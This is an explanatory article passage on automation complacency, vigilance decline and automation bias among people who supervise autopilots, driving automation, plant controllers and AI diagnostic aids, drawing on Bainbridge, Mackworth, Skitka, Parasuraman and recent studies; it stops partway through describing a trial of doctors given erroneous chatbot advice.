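# Automation complacency and failed handoffs between AI systems and human supervisors

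## What a human backup is supposed to do

Many automated systems depend on a person who watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch cars that steer and brake for themselves, clinicians watch patient monitors and prescribing software, and software developers approve the commands that an AI agent proposes to run. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this arrangement supervisory control. Manufacturers and regulators often count on that person when they judge whether a system is safe enough to use.

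An intervention usually involves a handoff, or takeover, in which control passes from the machine to the person. Some handoffs are planned, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot before landing. Others happen in an emergency, with or without a warning from the machine. Emergency handoffs sometimes fail because of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system so little that the supervisor misses its failures, even ones they may be able to handle. Attentive supervisors can also fail if they misread what they see, get control too late, or have lost the skill to use it.

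### The chain from noticing to acting

A backup has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out while there is still time to recover. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the car industry's standard for classifying driving automation, describes a similar sequence, in which the person or system watching the road detects, recognises and classifies objects and events, prepares a response, and executes it.

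Suppose a deep fryer has a thermostat that holds the oil at a set temperature while the cook does something else. The thermostat sticks and the oil begins to smoke. The cook has to see or smell the smoke, realise that the oil is overheating, decide to cut the power and put the lid on, and do it before the oil catches fire. A cook who fails at one of these steps is not helped by being good at the others. A cook in the next room doesn't notice the smoke. A cook who mistakes the smoke for burnt crumbs opens a window and keeps frying. A cook who understands what is happening but throws water on the burning oil turns a small fire into a large one.

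A supervisor who is good at each step may still be a mediocre backup, because all four steps must succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a supervisor completes each step 95% of the time when the earlier steps have gone well. All four steps then succeed 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. This is a simplification, since real supervisors do not work through the steps so neatly, and an expert may recognise a fault and react to it almost in one movement.

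### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of the driver

Driving has the most explicit definition of the human backup's role. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because the human has a completely different role at each.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road, detect what the system cannot recognise, correct its errors, and take over at once when necessary. *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarises this as "You drive, you monitor." The driver has these duties for the whole trip, even when their hands and feet have nothing to do.

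At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, including watching the road, as long as it stays within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise and may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, which signals them to resume control. SAE International expects this person to be "receptive", which it distinguishes from monitoring. Someone who becomes aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, for example, was not necessarily monitoring it. The person must also react to obvious failures even without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

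The standard is vague about how long the person has to respond. The system should be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, and the request should come early enough for an appropriate response. At Level 3, the machine therefore does most of the noticing, but the person must still understand the situation, choose a response and act within a short time, possibly after half an hour of attending to something else.

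At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its set conditions. It brings itself to a safe stop if it meets a fault or reaches the edge of those conditions, so the person on board is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 car may still prompt someone to drive when the motorway ends. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a web page on the SAE standard written in plain language, explains that you must answer the prompt at Level 3 to stay safe, but at Level 4 you need to answer it only to reach your destination.

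A driving automation level describes the manufacturer's design intention. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could establish it. The design and user instructions also determine the human's role, regardless of what the user does, so a Level 2 driver who is reading messages still has the job of supervising. The classification is not evidence that people can perform the role a level gives them.

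### Hits, misses and false alarms

At any moment during a watch, there either is or isn't a problem, and the person monitoring either responds or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Problem present | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Watcher responds** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Watcher does not respond** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is hits divided by all real problems (hits plus misses). The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all occasions when nothing was wrong (false alarms plus correct rejections). Both are needed because overall accuracy is nearly useless when problems are rare. If a machine fails in one hour out of 10,000, a supervisor who never responds to anything is right in 9,999 of those hours but has a hit rate of zero, so years of uneventful supervision do not show that the backup works.

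A supervisor who responds to weaker signs of trouble will catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. Designers of machines face the same tradeoff, and their choice determines what is left for the human to do. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors might mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and needless hard braking at high speed endangers the traffic behind.

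Ford accepted missed detections to avoid false alarms, and the driver has to catch what the system misses. The owner's manual carries general warnings about the cruise control but does not specifically mention this limit. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. The NTSB found no record that the Ford or its driver braked or steered before the impact.

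### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation of why a sensible designer would give a person a job like this is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after a continuous industrial process, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* defines an irony as a result directly opposite to the one people would expect.

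She began with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove the operator from the system. She observed that designers' own errors can also be a major source of operating trouble, though she conceded that the figures were hard to interpret and that those who held them were reluctant to publish. More importantly, the designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support the person doing them.

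Automation typically leaves people with two tasks: monitoring the system and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

She cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

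If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer applies them faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, so even a perfectly attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is applying them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, so it is hard to see on what basis the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Of all her arguments, this one depends least on human frailty and applies most directly to any machine that outperforms its supervisor.

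An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and later experiments have measured how much and how fast. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore take over as a novice. Such an operator also finds the feedback hard to interpret, because the swings may come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy corrections.

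Knowledge also fades, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has no time for this and has to act on minimal information.

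If a takeover is necessary, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator will need to take unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made them less skilled and very busy.

The paper is five pages long and contains almost no data of its own. The half-hour limit rests on a single citation from 1950, and "impossible" is a strong word for it. Some of the most memorable details are anecdotes, such as the plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The paper's strength is its reasoning, which does not depend on the technology of 1983. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology and concluded that machines had become faster and more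 reliable but the ironies remained. They could not say how widespread the problems were, because they had only published or reported cases. Whether Bainbridge's argument holds in general is still in dispute.

### Her remedies, and her doubts about them

Bainbridge offered remedies for nearly every problem she raised, but noted difficulties with most of them. Where an operator must notice a rare event quickly, she recommended alarms, and alarms on the alarms if necessary, but warned that many flashing red lights confuse more than they help. She also suggested displaying target values beside the actual ones. But operators will not watch a display if the computer behind it hardly ever fails, and a computer that can calculate the targets can also do the monitoring.

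She also asked that automatic systems fail obviously. A good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the fault is beyond control. This suggests that the controller should also monitor for unusual movements in what it controls. Where a person must follow the machine's decisions in detail, the machine should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient. She rejected the popular idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because they would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study by Arye Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

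Her advice on takeovers depended on how easily the process could be shut down and how quickly it could fail. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. Engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In slower failures, operators might buy time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

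In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills through a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or through simulator practice where that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to think for themselves when no procedure applies. The most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because they rarely require manual intervention and so give operators little practice on the job.

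Her last group of proposals kept the person in the work and had the computer assist by advising, catching errors, or taking over some decisions when the load was high. She saw problems with these too. Following advice is slower than acting on one's own plan and gives no practice in planning. Operators may learn little about the plant from a display that is very easy to read, since people remember best what they have had to think about. And the operator must know which tasks the computer has taken over, or the two will repeat the mistakes of human teams in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

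### Four ways for a backup to fail

Bainbridge's operators fail at different points. The simplest failure is not noticing the fault, because the supervisor is looking elsewhere or has stopped looking. A supervisor can also notice a fault but misunderstand it, like the pilot who sees the aircraft descend but believes the autopilot is in a different mode. Others understand the fault but act too late, like a driver who reads the situation correctly and brakes correctly, but a second after it was necessary. The delay can arise at any step, because all the steps share the same available time. Finally, a supervisor can choose the wrong response or carry out the right one badly, as when the retired expert sets the plant oscillating.

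A single accident can involve several of these failures, and fixing one may not fix the others. A louder alarm helps an operator who has drifted off, but not one who doesn't know what the alarm means. Simulator practice improves how well people respond, but the driver at 74.7 mph was looking at a screen and never began to respond.

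## Why attention fades during long watches

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist whom the Royal Air Force (RAF) asked for help during the Second World War. The RAF's radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for radar blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published by National Academies Press, recounts that they missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard.

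### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a laboratory task as dull as watching a radar screen. A person watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second. About a dozen times each half-hour, or in fewer than one movement in a hundred, the pointer jumped two steps, and the person had to report it.

In Mackworth's experiments, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* how people who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone call while they watched, and their detection rose sharply when someone called after an hour to encourage them to try harder. But people did no better when Mackworth warned them to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone". The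 interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) take this view in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, and add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as time on watch grows, has since appeared in hundreds of laboratory studies. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 of them and concluded that the loss is rapid, small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when the signal involved movement, as on Mackworth's clock, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He considered the data poor because few experimenters had given people enough practice, and some people detected far more signals during the watch than in the earlier test meant to measure their normal ability. Half an hour is therefore a rough figure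 for simple tasks, and in very demanding ones detection can start to fall within five minutes.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

A watcher may miss a problem because it no longer stands out, or may notice something slightly odd and decide not to report it. Signal detection theory distinguishes these cases using the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

The theory supposes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence of a problem. Random noise makes the amount vary, so an ordinary event sometimes looks suspicious and a real problem sometimes looks ordinary. The watcher reports a problem when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from real problems and the average from ordinary events, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between those averages. If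 H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the watcher is reluctant to report problems.

Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 85% to 70% during a shift, while false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. At the start, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64, so sensitivity (d′) is 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68 and response bias (c) is −½ (1.04 − 1.64) = 0.30. By the end, d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76.

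| | Start of shift | End of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The watcher now misses twice as many problems, mostly because they have become less willing to report. They can still distinguish problems from ordinary events almost as well as before. If their sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 2.68 and only their criterion for reporting had moved, the hit rate would still have fallen to about 73%.

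A clearer display helps watchers who can no longer tell signals from non-signals, but those who have become reluctant to report signals need a reason to do so, such as a lower penalty for false alarms. This reluctance may be reasonable, because people who expect frequent signals at the start of a watch learn that signals are rare and report fewer of them. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation.

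### Which tasks reduce sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also falls. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a shift in criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity in a different task. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Others listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which didn't require remembering a standard. Hits and false alarms declined in both tasks, but sensitivity (d′) fell only among people who judged loudness at the faster rate of 30 sounds a minute.

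See and colleagues (1995) tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, by an average effect size of 0.71 (the drop from the first to the last period, divided by a measure of the variation in scores). They concluded that the loss was much more common than Parasuraman had thought.

The effect of pace depended on the task. When people compared a physical feature, such as brightness, with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged symbols, such as digits, without a remembered standard, it rose from near zero to 0.5. A faster pace slightly reduced the loss when they judged physical features without a remembered standard or symbols with one.

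Many of these measurements may be wrong because watchers raise so few false alarms. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 85% to 70% and their true false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Their d′ stays at 3.61, so only the criterion moves. But if each period contains 100 ordinary events, the watcher will probably raise no false alarms in either period. Researchers can't calculate z for a rate of zero, so they often substitute half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. They would then find that d′ dropped from 3.61 to 3.10.

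Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that this error explains much of the apparent loss in modern experiments. They asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in words for other animals to prompt false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and these lures, the criterion shifted but sensitivity did not. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that the experiment was not an appropriate way to measure either sensitivity or the criterion. Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no kind of watch causes a real loss.

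### Exhausted, bored or distracted

The criterion and d′ describe what changes in a watcher's reports without explaining why. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, defended the theory that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replenish it. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to studies in which people gave vigilance tasks high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) reviews experiments that also support the theory, in which accuracy fell more over time when people also had to remember locations. But a high workload score shows only that watching feels hard, and resisting boredom could feel hard too. Mackworth's telephone call is also difficult to reconcile with the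 theory, because a short message should not restore mental resources that have been used up.

According to underload theories, by contrast, watching demands too little. In the "mindlessness" account, people begin to respond automatically, while in the mind-wandering account, they keep thinking just as actively, but about something else. People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and those whose minds wander more tend to perform worse. But underload alone does not easily explain why adding a memory task makes the decline steeper.

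Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a compromise called resource control, in which mental capacity stays the same throughout a watch but the ability to direct it weakens, so more of it goes to the watcher's own thoughts. This explains how people can find a task tiring and still daydream through it. The theory is hard to distinguish from depletion because both predict that the task gets less attention over time.

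Mind wandering can also distort the calculation of d′. If the watcher who starts with 85% hits and 5% false alarms is inattentive about 18% of the time by the end of the shift, but performs exactly as before the rest of the time, hits fall to 70% and false alarms to about 4%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.26 and a criterion of 0.61, so the watcher appears less perceptive and more reluctant to report signals, although neither changed while they were attending.

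McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated these possibilities by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it, which produces an S-shaped curve. A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals, and a change in how often people guess "yes" moves the bottom. In 99 young adults, they found a more cautious criterion, some loss of sensitivity and more frequent lapses.

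Most later tests have confirmed the criterion shift and the lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) reanalysed data from 553 people and found no change in sensitivity. They suggested that people in McCarley and Yamani's task had gradually forgotten the standard. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), with McCarley and Yamani as coauthors, ran a preregistered replication and attributed most of the decline to criterion shifts and lapses.

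The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment in which 356 people judged the gap between two small marks. The researchers used a fast pace and visual noise to provoke a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with another task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

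In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley devised a task that may be the closest to an operator's work. People saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged whether the average was abnormal. Over the session they lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but they also got better at estimating the average. These changes partly cancelled out, and performance barely changed.

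The evidence therefore suggests that, at least in these tasks, people miss signals more because they become reluctant to respond or their attention lapses than because they get worse at seeing them. However, these tasks are much busier than most supervision. Gyles and colleagues presented 40 sets of readings a minute, 20% of them abnormal, while a driver supervising a good Level 2 system may go months without seeing it make a serious error. For such a driver, lapses are probably more dangerous than reluctance, because someone whose mind is elsewhere misses a stopped lorry as easily as a faint mark on a screen. Cameras that track a driver's gaze can catch some lapses, but not those of a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about work.

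### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in searches that last seconds. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

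Some of these misses may come from people pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found the effect in further experiments and traced it to a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. They missed 12% in a test session where half the cases showed cancer.

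Breaks can restore a tired watcher, but problems stay just as rare. Someone who supervises a reliable machine faces the difficulty of watching for rare problems from the first minute, along with any decline in attention over the shift and any complacency that the machine's good record encourages.

### Planting false targets

If rare targets are the problem, one remedy is to make them more common. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The software tells screeners when they have caught a test threat and when they have missed one. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would almost never get from real ones, and managers can measure how many test threats each screener finds.

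Laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect this to work. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people less reluctant to report rare targets. Most failed, but after a short burst of frequent targets with full feedback, people stayed more willing to report targets through a period when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Mackworth found that feedback also reduces the decline in performance over time. Robison, Flores and Rudd report in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) that this benefit depends partly on the watcher's cognitive ability.

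The evidence from airports is weaker, because real bombs are too rare to show whether screeners who find more projected ones would also find more real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of projected threats, and about a third showed visual flaws or implausible situations, so a screener could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. If planted targets work by making people readier to report, they will also lead to more searches of harmless bags.

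The method suits X-ray images because a false weapon on a screen endangers nobody. It is much harder to apply to a car or an aircraft, where it would mean introducing deliberate malfunctions, which Bainbridge rejected.

### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that the decline in attention is "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argued that experimenters create it by forcing people to stare at tedious displays that they did not choose and cannot change. People rarely worry about the attention span of a birdwatcher who chooses to wait all morning for a rare warbler. If Hancock is right, the decline results more from the design of the job than from the limits of the human mind.

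Some laboratory results support him. In several experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In a radar simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 48 men watched a screen for two hours for changes to aircraft. Those watching 16 aircraft became slower to notice changes, while those watching 4 or 8 did not. Changing the task can evidently remove the decline.

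The vigilance decrement is usually defended as a real-world effect on the grounds that it was found among radar observers, whose lives and ships were at stake, before it was found in the laboratory. Gyles and colleagues also cite studies that found it in more naturalistic tasks. But good field evidence is scarce, and some of it is reassuring. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) had 22 screeners at an international airport inspect cabin bags for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while a comparison group kept to the 20 minutes that European rules allow. The hit rate stayed stable over the hour when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, the screeners sped up and found fewer threats as the hour went on.

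## Automation complacency and automation bias

Mackworth's observers had no task except watching and no machine to help them. People who supervise automation usually have other work, and they know how well the machine has performed so far. Both affect how closely they check it, and checking too little is called automation complacency. Automation bias is a related problem in which people follow a machine's advice, or take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well, instead of checking the evidence. For example, a nurse is complacent if she stops looking in on a patient because the bedside monitor has never missed anything. She shows automation bias if she gives a drug because the prescribing software recommends it, even though the chart in front of her lists an allergy to it.

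Complacency depends on the person's other tasks and on how reliable the machine has been, whereas the vigilance decrement grows with time on watch. A supervisor can therefore be complacent in the first minute of a shift because the machine worked perfectly all last month.

### Missing a failure while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine always detected the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it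 switched between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine changed in reliability. Overall, they caught about 33% of failures, while the other group caught about 82%. For some people in the constant condition, the routine missed almost half of all malfunctions. Steady performance may therefore encourage people to stop checking, even when the performance is poor.

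When people's only task was watching the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. The gauges were evidently easy to read, so the misses came from how people divided their attention between tasks.

Failures in this experiment came every few minutes, much more often than most supervisors see them. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the routine failed only once in a 30-minute session. Most people noticed the failure when the gauges were their only task, but only about half did when they also had to steer and manage fuel. They were also less likely to notice a failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so complacency and the vigilance decrement are not entirely separate in practice.

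### Following the machine's advice, and its silence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how people respond to an aid that tells them what to do. Eighty students tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

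The aid gave no prompt for six of the experiment's 100 events, and anyone who failed to respond to one of these made an error of omission. For another six, it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and anyone who followed it made an error of commission. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the averages.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
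| Correct responses, 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for people without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Over the whole experiment, the aid improved performance. People without it did better only where it failed, which is the result emphasized in the published abstract.

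How much the aid helps depends on how often it fails. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If people relied on it to the same extent, it would stop helping overall once it was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation weights all errors equally, but in an aircraft a few errors matter far more than the rest.

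Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little reason to care about a simulated engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots could check the warning against five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

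Skitka suggested several reasons, such as that people want to save effort and tend to defer to a computer as an authority. She also compared the aid to a teammate, since people often work less hard when others share the job. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. However, they might have relied on it for some other reason and only described it that way afterwards.

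In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a partner made no difference to how often they followed wrong instructions or failed to act when the system gave none (omissions). Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling people that they must check made no difference either. Only teaching people about the two errors helped. It reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. People can check an instruction when it arrives, but they have no particular moment to check when the system gives none.

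### The first failure

Skitka's students expected the aid to make mistakes and soon saw several. A supervisor whose machine has always worked lacks that experience when it first fails. First failures are hard to study because each person can provide only one. After that, they know the machine can fail.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that was correct for several trials. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid. The working aid made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less demanding, and its failure reversed all three benefits. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, while missing advice mainly slowed people down.

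Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias. Skitka instead counts errors of omission as automation bias, but the comparison between missing and wrong advice is useful under either definition. Someone whose aid gives no advice may realise that they have to work out the answer, while someone given a wrong answer may see no reason to do so. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when they have low confidence. That would help only if an aid's confidence drops when it is wrong, and an aid can be very confident in a wrong answer.

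### Attention as the common cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain complacency and bias together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. In their model, a machine's reliability and consistency, the person's attitudes and the workload all affect how ready the person is to leave things to the machine. When several tasks compete for attention, the person then shifts attention from the raw information, such as the gauges, to other work. Most of the time the machine is right and nothing bad happens, which encourages the person to check even less. Noticing a failure can push them back towards checking, but failures are rare when the machine is very reliable.

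This feedback loop would explain one of their main conclusions, that simple practice does not cure complacency, because people who practice with a machine that works learn that checking is unnecessary. They also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), for example, gave professional air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close to each other. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid.

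Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment supports a weaker claim. Training reduced errors of commission, but people still obeyed more than two of six wrong instructions.

A supervisor's attention can move away from information they are still looking at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the information that would have exposed it, while others had looked at the contradictory information and discounted it. Requiring supervisors to open every relevant reading would therefore catch only some of these errors.

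### Calibrated trust

If people check a machine less because they trust it, one remedy is to calibrate their trust, which means matching it to what the machine can do. John Lee and Katrina See set out this idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that something will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it or switch it off when it would have helped. Designers should therefore aim for appropriate trust, which may be less than users already have.

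Lee and See add that a person's trust should vary with the situation. A BlueCruise driver might trust the car to stay in its lane but not to notice a stopped vehicle when traveling at 70 mph. Another driver might trust the system moderately in every situation. Both could have the same average level of trust, but only the first knows when to be ready to brake.

Experience is a poor way to learn a system's failure rate when failures are rare. If a system fails on one trip in 100, a driver still has about a 5% chance of making 300 trips without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean record of 300 trips is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it doesn't show whether the rate is one in 500 or one in 500,000. The driver has to get that information from somebody with much more data, usually the manufacturer.

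Even people with accurate beliefs about a machine may not check it the right amount. Slides on trust calibration from the National Academies distinguish trust from dependence, meaning how much people actually rely on the machine, and note that the two often correlate only weakly. Students in Skitka's study estimated on average that the aid detected 81% of events, when it detected 94%, so their stated trust was too low. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who rated the aid lower did make fewer errors, so beliefs had some influence, but warning people that a machine is unreliable is not enough to ensure they check it properly.

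### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Much of the early medical evidence came from image reading. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found that when detection software failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, readers using the software were less likely to find it than readers working without it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

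Language models give advice on a wider range of problems and can supply a plausible argument for each answer. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that tested whether doctors notice when this advice is wrong. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group had access to the original recommendations, while the other had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six.

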